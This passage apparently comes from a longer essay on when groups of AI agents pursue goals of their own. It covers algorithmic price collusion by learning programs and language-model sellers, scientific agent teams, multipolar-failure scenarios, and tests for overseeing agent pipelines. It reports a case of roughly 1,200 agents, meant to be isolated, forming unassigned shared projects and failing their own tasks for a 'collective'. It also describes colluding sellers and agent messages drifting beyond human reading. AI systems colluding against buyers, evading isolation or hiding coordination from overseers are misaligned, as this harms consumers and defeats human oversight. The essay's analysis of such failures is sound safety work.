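Kirman raises two further problems with using such a model for oversight. A representative that fits the data before a policy change may not fit afterwards. In one model, a new rule about borrowing to buy shares affected only some investors, so the old representative gave the wrong prediction for the market. The representative can also prefer one situation to another when every consumer prefers the second. This resembles the case of the three employees who bought a guard that none of them wanted, except that here no committee made the decision.

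Kirman also describes work in which differences between consumers make total demand more regular than individual demand, so these results do not show that total demand is usually chaotic. In one example, by Jean-Michel Grandmont, consumers with sufficiently varied preferences produce a single stable equilibrium even if they do not maximise anything, provided they keep to their budgets. As with the random traders, orderly market behaviour can come from budgets and variety, without a collective goal.

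### Forcing a seller to cut its price

The best evidence for a goal concerns a few sellers rather than a whole market. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated market in which two learning programs set prices for competing products. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

Each program used *Q-learning*. It kept a table with a score, Q, for each of 15 possible prices in each of 225 situations, where a situation is the pair of prices that the two sellers charged last. After every period it updated one score:

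new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the next situation)

Here α is the speed of learning and δ is the weight given to the future. The programs chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest score. Learning usually took hundreds of thousands of periods.

Two prices are useful for comparison. The competitive price, about 1.47, is the one at which neither seller could earn more by changing its own price alone. A single owner of both firms would charge about 1.93. Calvano and colleagues measured the sellers' success by

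profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (single owner's profit − competitive profit)

The programs earned between 70 and 90 per cent of the extra profit that full collusion would have earned over competition. High profits alone could have resulted from the programs failing to learn that a lower price would earn more. Calvano and colleagues therefore ran a perturbation test. After the programs had settled, they forced one to cut its price for a single period, then let both follow their learned strategies and observed how they responded.

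The other program cut its own price in response. When both had been charging 1.78, it cut its price by about 13 per cent, to roughly 1.54, regardless of the size of the first cut. The prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the first cut left the seller that made it worse off, typically by 3 to 4 per cent of its long-run profit. After a small forced cut, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them again. Calvano and colleagues argue that this further drop makes sense as a punishment but would be unlikely in a system that merely settles back to its resting point.

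The overshoot is not decisive, because a ball pushed uphill also keeps going for a moment before it rolls back. Two controls provide stronger evidence. Programs without memory cannot punish a price cut, and their profit gains were modest. Punishment should have little effect on programs that give little weight to future profits, and when the discount factor δ fell to 0.35, the profit gain dropped from over 80 per cent to 16 per cent. Up to 12 of those 16 points could come from the limited choice of prices. The high prices therefore depended on the programs being able to respond to each other and giving enough weight to future profits.

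The programs also differ from Smith's students in the source of their target. In Smith's markets, the cards largely determined the final price. Calvano and colleagues used the same costs and demand in 1,000 sessions, yet pairs that converged on one price settled anywhere from 1.62 to 1.97. In 92 per cent of sessions, the programs returned to their own long-run prices from every possible pair of starting prices. Something in the two learned strategies stored the target, much as flatworm tissue stores a number of heads. Pairing programs from different sessions could show whether one program stores it alone.

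It is less clear that the pair has the goal of maximising its joint profit. A single owner who had to cut one price for a day would restore it the next day rather than start a price war. When one seller had lower costs, joint profit would have been highest if that seller had expanded and the other had contracted. But the programs divided the gain in favour of the less efficient seller, and the profit gain fell from 85 to 71 per cent as the difference in costs grew. The goal of keeping prices well above the competitive level therefore describes these pairs better than the goal of earning as much as possible together.

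### Whether the programs really collude

Economists disagree about how often learning programs collude and how often they only appear to. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, reviews several explanations that treat high prices as artefacts of how the programs learn. Programs may stop exploring before they discover that undercutting is profitable, or the structure of the learning rule may produce high prices by itself. The outcome also depends on whether a program learns only from the price it charged or also works out what other prices would have earned.

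Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reply in *Algorithmic Collusion* that programs that explore at random do learn genuine collusion, and that some of the contrary results come from programs that explore mechanically. The forced price cut helps distinguish genuine collusion from mistakenly high prices. If high prices are a mistake, a seller that cuts its price should profit, but in the 2020 experiment it nearly always lost. That is a good answer for those programs, but it does not show that other learning methods would produce the same strategies.

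The collusion also weakens as the number of sellers grows. The profit gain was 85 per cent with two sellers, 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four. A real firm would be unlikely to let a program experiment with its prices for hundreds of thousands of periods.

### Language models as sellers

Language models avoid the long training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in essentially the same market for 300 periods. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales, and could leave itself notes. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention cooperation or the kind of competitor it had.

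Prices ended above the competitive level in both versions of the experiment, but the wording of the prompt made a large difference. When the prompt told the agents not to take actions that "undermine profitability", profits were close to the monopoly level. Profits were lower when the prompt mentioned that a price below the competitor's usually leads to more sales. The general result also held with the newer GPT-5.2.

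Fish and colleagues then tested whether a fear of price wars kept prices high. They went back to early periods of finished runs, replaced one agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its other notes and continued the run. The agent set substantially higher prices than it had originally. Because the test changed the seller's plan instead of blocking its route to a goal, it shows that such a plan can affect prices. It doesn't establish that this fear explains most of the high prices, since only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war.

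Lee's October 2026 experiment suggests that language models may not defend high prices the way the learning programs did. It used four sellers and the cheapest model from each of four providers, and ran every combination 20 times, for 200 periods each. The competitive price was 1.33, and a single owner of all four sellers would have charged 2.05.

| Models in the market | Average price | Profit gain | Runs that settled |
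|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 20 of 20 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 5 of 20 |

The GPT sellers charged the most but earned less than competitive sellers would, because their prices drifted so high that many customers bought nothing. The sellers never settled on anything, but an observer who looked only at prices would have mistaken their behavior for the strongest collusion in the experiment. In four of the Gemini runs, all the sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00 and described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. The price was stable, but it gave each of them less than half the competitive profit.

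In the first 30 periods, Claude and Gemini sellers responded to about half of all new undercuts. After that, Claude sellers responded by cutting their own prices only 18 per cent of the time, and Gemini sellers 22 per cent. A competitor could exploit this with a large cut. If three sellers hold their price at 2.05 and the fourth drops to 1.50, the fourth seller's profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34 and the others' profits fall to 0.08 each. The high prices may have lasted mainly because no seller tried such a cut. However, Lee counted undercuts as small as one cent, which may not be worth punishing, and did not force any seller to make a larger one. Forcing a larger cut and observing the response, as Calvano and colleagues did, would settle the matter.

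The evidence that regulators should want sellers to use different models is weak. The market with one of each model had almost no profit gain, but its difference from the single-model markets was no longer statistically significant after Lee corrected for the number of comparisons. The mixture of Gemini and Claude also had a higher profit gain than either model alone.

### Petrol stations and online shops

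Field data cannot show what sellers would do after a forced price cut, but some of it suggests interaction between them. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024), which found that profit margins in places with two competing stations rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. If the software had just been better at finding profitable prices, one adopter should have been enough to raise margins at least a little. The pattern fits collusion better, although stations choose when to adopt software and other things may change at the same time.

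Musolff's research on Amazon also found repricing patterns consistent with collusion. But software can raise prices in other ways. In another study from Lee's review, Brown and MacKay found that prices rose for all sellers when only some adopted faster pricing technology. A slower seller may hesitate to cut its price if it knows a faster one can undercut it at once, and this could happen without any shared target.

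The field studies mostly concern older software, so they provide little evidence about language models. But Fish and colleagues report that Delta and Virgin Atlantic have already adopted pricing tools based on generative AI.

### A goal inside a market that has none

A group of sellers can have a goal that the market around it lacks. In the market that Calvano and colleagues simulated, the two sellers benefited from high prices, while the buyers, represented by a fixed demand formula, would have benefited from low ones. Prices were well above cost, contrary to what we would predict by treating the whole market as one agent that maximises the gains from trade. Treating the two sellers as one firm gives roughly the right price and correctly predicts that it will recover after a forced cut, but it does not predict the price war in between.

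Treating the sellers as one system doesn't settle whose goal the high prices serve. Competing firms may all buy their software from one vendor, whose instructions keep prices high. A shared prompt might similarly make a team of coding agents keep restoring an old module. A regulator could test this by changing the vendor's instructions in copies of the software and checking whether the copies still respond to a rival's price cut by lowering their own prices, then return to a high price.

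The remedy for high prices depends on whether punishment sustains them. Lee describes a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which pairs of language models chose how much to produce. Prohibiting collusion in the prompt did not reduce it, but outside enforcement did. If punishment sustains high prices, protecting a seller that cuts its price could also work, because the others could no longer make the cut unprofitable. This protection would not lower prices among Lee's GPT sellers, whose customers paid even more although the sellers had no stable price to defend.

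## Deployed agent teams and pipelines: what to align and what to monitor

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each described a large team of AI agents that had produced a scientific result. People chose the goal in both cases, and reaching an assigned goal does not show that a team has a goal of its own. It therefore matters who steered the work and what records they kept.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

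The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For roughly 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its agents proved that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

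OpenAI's staff asked some groups of agents to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove that flows can break down. Agents could send messages only within their own group. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Staff also encouraged the groups to try different approaches, used the company's coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group, and shared these ideas in new prompts. The successful group received this kind of guidance. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians.

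OpenAI did not say whether any agent led the others within a group. Even if none did, the team would not be a clear case of a distributed system in the sense used here, because staff told each group the overall goal. Agents that staff moved from other problems apparently took up the new problem, which also suggests that the goal came from the prompts. If the agents had kept returning to a problem after staff told them to stop, one could argue that the team had a goal of its own.

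Partway through, staff replaced the model behind the agents with a more fully trained version, and the search continued. The new model could work from the same prompts and earlier results, so the continued search isn't evidence that the team had its own goal either.

### A search through DNA databases

Anthropic's agent team had less guidance while running. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, reports that scientists gave the agents a single brief to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent planned and ran each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. The search lasted 21.5 hours without human input and took 949 agent sessions, which may not all have run at the same time.

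The agents sent 19 reports to human reviewers. One described an unknown enzyme system beside a long series of DNA repeats, a layout that resembles the bacterial defence system CRISPR. An agent discovered it during a side investigation. While reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme, the agent noticed the repeats, counted them, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before filing its report.

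In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues reconstructed these steps from saved transcripts and linked the agent's behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. They point out that a conventional search program would miss this kind of anomaly because it sorts its results by features chosen in advance. The agent's detour was flexible, but it served its assigned task, so it is not evidence of a new goal.

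How independently the agents worked is in dispute. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) says its scientists gave "only high-level direction". The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a University of Copenhagen researcher has doubts. The researcher's team had shared its research with Claude, and the researcher said the new finding matched it. The saved sessions can show which agent noticed the repeats and what it did next, but not everything that shaped the model beforehand.

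### What the records can show

Anthropic's reviewers had 19 reports to read, but OpenAI's agents sent 2.7 million messages while they worked on Navier–Stokes. At ten seconds per message, one person would need 7,500 hours, or nearly four working years, to read them all. The overseer of such a team has to rely on samples or on other AI models, and should decide beforehand what they need to learn from the records.

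To find out whose goal a team is pursuing, an overseer needs to know which instructions and shared notes each agent read before it acted. The overseer also needs saved versions of the prompts, notes and models, because many perturbation tests involve returning a copy of the team to an earlier state. Some products already keep part of this information. Claude Science, a research tool from Anthropic, provides an auditable history with every output. Its users deal with a coordinating agent that can launch others, which gives an overseer a more obvious place to start looking than a team of equals would.

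### Harm without a collective goal

A group may not need a goal to cause serious harm. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes processes that tend to play out regardless of which agents carry out which steps. A harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and different people may lead at different times. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to go somewhere else than to persuade one person to leave the group.

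Critch's main example is an imaginary "production web", in which companies let AI software take over their management and competitors that refuse fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, until they use up resources that people need to survive. In a second version, companies automate engineering before management. In a third, banks automate to keep up with the companies, whereas in the first the companies stop using banks. All three end the same way because competition keeps rewarding faster production, no matter who does it. Critch concludes that aligning or shutting down one company's AI might not be enough, and that society may also have to reduce the competitive pressure.

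Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, explains that roles and market structure account for such outcomes better than the choices of particular firms do. Critch also imagines two countries that each promise to destroy the other if attacked. A false alarm starts a war whether a machine retaliates automatically or an official follows standing orders to retaliate, so replacing the machine with a person does not help if the policy stays the same.

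Critch avoids calling these processes agents. Some would still meet the minimal definition of goal-directedness used here, since they return to their course after a disturbance. The walkers return to theirs, although each already wants to reach the restaurant. The production web is a weaker case because Critch wrote all the versions, so their shared ending is an assumption. To test it, a researcher could look for industries where regulators blocked one form of automation and check whether another soon replaced it.

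*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a related argument about whole societies. Economies and states now serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because both need human work to run. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60 per cent of GDP, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. If AI replaces most workers, people lose their main source of income, and companies have less reason to produce what people want. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to respond to its citizens. Companies can also use their growing wealth to influence the laws that might have restrained them.

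This can happen even if no AI system seeks power. People might remain rich but lose their influence over the economy, or they might be unable to afford land and energy because AI systems can use both more profitably. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

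Critics of the production web argue that it does depend on misaligned members, because an AI that faithfully served its company's shareholders would not let them run out of food. Competition may force companies to produce efficiently, but it does not determine what their owners do with the profits. The best answer is that owners may give up control themselves. A board that fears its competitors may tell its AI to stop asking for approval because waiting takes too long. The AI obeys, yet the company drifts away from what the board would have chosen, and no board can slow down alone without falling behind. This makes harm from obedient systems plausible, but it also suggests that boards could remedy the problem by agreeing to slow down together.

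*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted. The upheaval that the scenario predicts could itself interrupt progress. If mass unemployment led to political conflict or a collapse in demand, investment in AI might fall, and the process could stall before people lost control. However, an interruption would not restore the bargaining power of workers whom AI had already replaced.

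### Groups that may acquire goals

Hammond and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists "emergent agency" among seven risk factors, meaning that a group of AI systems may develop capabilities or goals that its members lack. In Critch's processes, competition drives the outcome, so changing the rules to reduce competition should weaken that outcome. A group with a goal of its own may instead find a way to reach the same outcome under the new rules.

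An incident in July 2026 is closer to this than either scientific search. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to be isolated from one another, formed shared projects that nobody had assigned, and that some risked failing their own tasks for the good of the "collective".

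Such sacrifices fit Watson's proposal to judge a whole by how well it resolves conflicts among its parts. But agents that share an objective may just be pooling their efforts, in which case the goal belongs to the members rather than to the whole. The investigators examined records after the event, so they could not remove the shared objective from some copies of the group to see whether the projects continued.

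### What to change, and who can change it

The right response depends on what sustains the outcome.

| What sustains the outcome | What to change | Sign that the change has worked |
|---|---|---|
| One or more members | Retrain, instruct or replace those members | The outcome stops and does not return while the other members carry on |
| Rules, rewards or shared instructions | Change these and keep the members | The same members now produce a different outcome |
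| A target that the group stores jointly | Rewrite the stored target, or change which members can communicate | The group returns to the new state after a disturbance |
| Nothing that anyone can identify | Set limits on the outcome and stop the system if it exceeds them | The harm stays within the limits |

A group can be treated as a unit even if its goal isn't stored in any single place. The flatworm researchers changed the number of heads by treating the whole piece of tissue. Similarly, a team's owner might have to correct every agent's private notes at the same time, since any agent with the old notes could spread them again.

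The owner may also lack the power to make the change. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework that they prepared for the Australian government, distinguish three tiers of governance:

- **Singular governance.** One organisation governs all the agents, so it can make any of the changes in the table.
- **Federated governance.** Several organisations run agents in a shared environment under agreed rules. Each can change its own agents, but changing the rules takes the consent of the others.
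- **Open environments.** Agents meet on public infrastructure that has no central authority. An organisation can restrict its own agents or withdraw them, but changing the wider system takes collective action.

Critch's production web belongs mostly to the third tier, which helps explain why no company in the story can stop it. The coding team that restores an old module belongs to the first tier.

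Reid and colleagues warn that human overseers may be unable to keep up with groups of agents, and that the agents' messages may drift into forms people cannot read. These problems make it risky to rely on reading messages. Monitoring outcomes avoids both, because an overseer can count deleted files or misled customers without understanding how the agents coordinated. But some of the harm has already happened by the time anyone can count it.

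Monitoring outcomes also fails if the monitor makes the same mistakes as the agents. The Gradient Institute points out that copies of one model can all fail in the same way, which can look exactly like genuine agreement. Ten approvals from ten copies may therefore be little better than one. At least one check should come from a person, a different kind of model or a direct measurement of the result.

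### The cost of each mistake

An owner who wrongly concludes that a team is a collective agent may spend weeks looking for a stored goal and overlook a simple cause, such as one sentence in a prompt. A company could also use the label to blame "the collective" for something its own reward scheme produced. An owner who misses a real collective goal may replace one agent, see an improvement for a few days and close the case before the other agents restore the old outcome.

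A rough calculation shows when testing is worthwhile. In this invented example, a set of tests costs $20,000, and a collective goal that nobody notices would cause $500,000 of damage. The tests detect such a goal 80 per cent of the time, early enough to prevent the damage. They also raise a false alarm for 10 per cent of ordinary teams, and each false alarm costs another $50,000. If p is the probability that the team has a collective goal, testing pays when

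0.8 × 500,000 × p > 20,000 + 0.1 × 50,000 × (1 − p)

which is true when p is above about 6 per cent. Greater possible damage lowers this threshold. If the damage were $5 million, the threshold would be about 0.6 per cent, so the owner should run the tests even if a collective goal seems very unlikely.

Some precautions make sense even if the team as a whole is unlikely to be pursuing a goal. An owner can check the outcome again a month after every repair and keep the ability to pause the whole team at once. Both take little effort and are useful whether the problem comes from a member, a rule or the group. Dismantling a useful team means losing the work it does, so it calls for much stronger evidence, unless the team is already causing serious harm.

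### Five tests on an invented pipeline

Suppose a health website runs a pipeline of three AI models. A writer drafts articles, a ranker fills the homepage with those it predicts will get the most clicks, and an advertising model sells the space beside them for as much as it can. Each week, the writer receives the ten highest-earning articles as examples. Over three months, the share of alarming headlines on the homepage has risen from 10 to 40 per cent and stayed there, although no instruction mentions alarm. The owner can run many copies of the pipeline, each for a small random group of readers, and leaves some unchanged for comparison.

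To displace the outcome, the owner edits the homepage so that 10 per cent of the headlines are alarming in some copies and 70 per cent in others, then stops interfering. The owner leaves the list of examples unchanged because it may store the target. If both sets of copies return to about 40 per cent, the pipeline corrects itself towards that level. This alone does not show that it has a goal, since a ball displaced in a bowl also returns to the bottom. If the low copies rise but the high ones do not fall, something is pushing alarm upwards and 40 per cent is not a set point. If all the copies stay where the owner put them, the original level may have been an accident that the pipeline preserved.

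The owner blocks the usual route by adding a filter that rejects alarming headlines. If alarm then moves into the pictures, opening paragraphs or adverts, the pipeline has other ways to reach the same result, and more filters will probably lead to more substitutes. To notice this, the owner needs people to rate whole pages, because a count of alarming headlines would fall either way. If celebrity gossip replaces alarm and earns just as much, the pipeline was more likely pursuing clicks or revenue than alarm. If nothing replaces it, the filter solves the problem even if the owner never learns the cause.

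The owner replaces each model in turn with one from a different developer, because a copy of the same model would probably have the same habits. If the alarm disappears only when the writer changes, the writer is the model to retrain. If the alarm persists whichever model the owner replaces, the owner replaces all three at once and clears the list of examples. If the alarm still comes back, it must depend on something that stayed in place, such as the ranker's instructions, the advertisers or the readers. This would be an agent-agnostic process in Critch's sense, and aligning the models one by one would not stop it. If the alarm does not come back, the old models or the examples were sustaining it, and the owner can restore each separately to find out which.

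An owner who suspects that the pipeline is pursuing advertising revenue can test this by altering the revenue reports in some copies so that calm articles seem to earn the most. If the share of alarming headlines does not change, reported revenue is probably not the target, and clicks are the next candidate. If the share falls, the reports influence the pipeline, and the owner can reduce alarming headlines by changing what the pipeline is rewarded for.

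After a few weeks, the owner restores the true reports. A quick return to 40 per cent would suggest that the pipeline only follows the latest figures. If the homepage stays calm, and becomes calm again after the owner adds alarming headlines by hand, the pipeline has stored the new target, much as the flatworms did. The list of examples is the obvious place to look for the target, and replacing that list in some copies of the pipeline would show whether it is there.

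The owner now builds two models from the results so far and compares their predictions. One treats the pipeline as a single agent that maximises revenue. The other treats it as three separate parts: a writer that imitates its examples, a ranker that maximises clicks and an advertising model that maximises revenue. Before making a new change, the owner writes down what each model predicts. Here, the change is that advertisers will pay twice as much to appear beside calm articles, while readers' habits stay the same. The one-agent model predicts that the share of alarming headlines will fall to 10 per cent. The three-part model predicts 35 per cent, because the ranker still promotes whatever readers click. The owner also records a third prediction, that the share will stay at its current 40 per cent.

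If the share falls to about 12 per cent in most copies, only the one-agent model predicted the result, and the owner could manage the pipeline as a unit by changing what earns money. The pipeline's goal may still have come from the owner, who told the advertising model to seek revenue and chose the writer's examples by their earnings. If the share is about 34 per cent, the three-part model is better, and the owner should change the ranker's instructions instead of negotiating with advertisers. If it stays at 40 per cent, neither model has improved on the assumption that nothing would change, and the owner should limit alarming content directly while looking for a better explanation.
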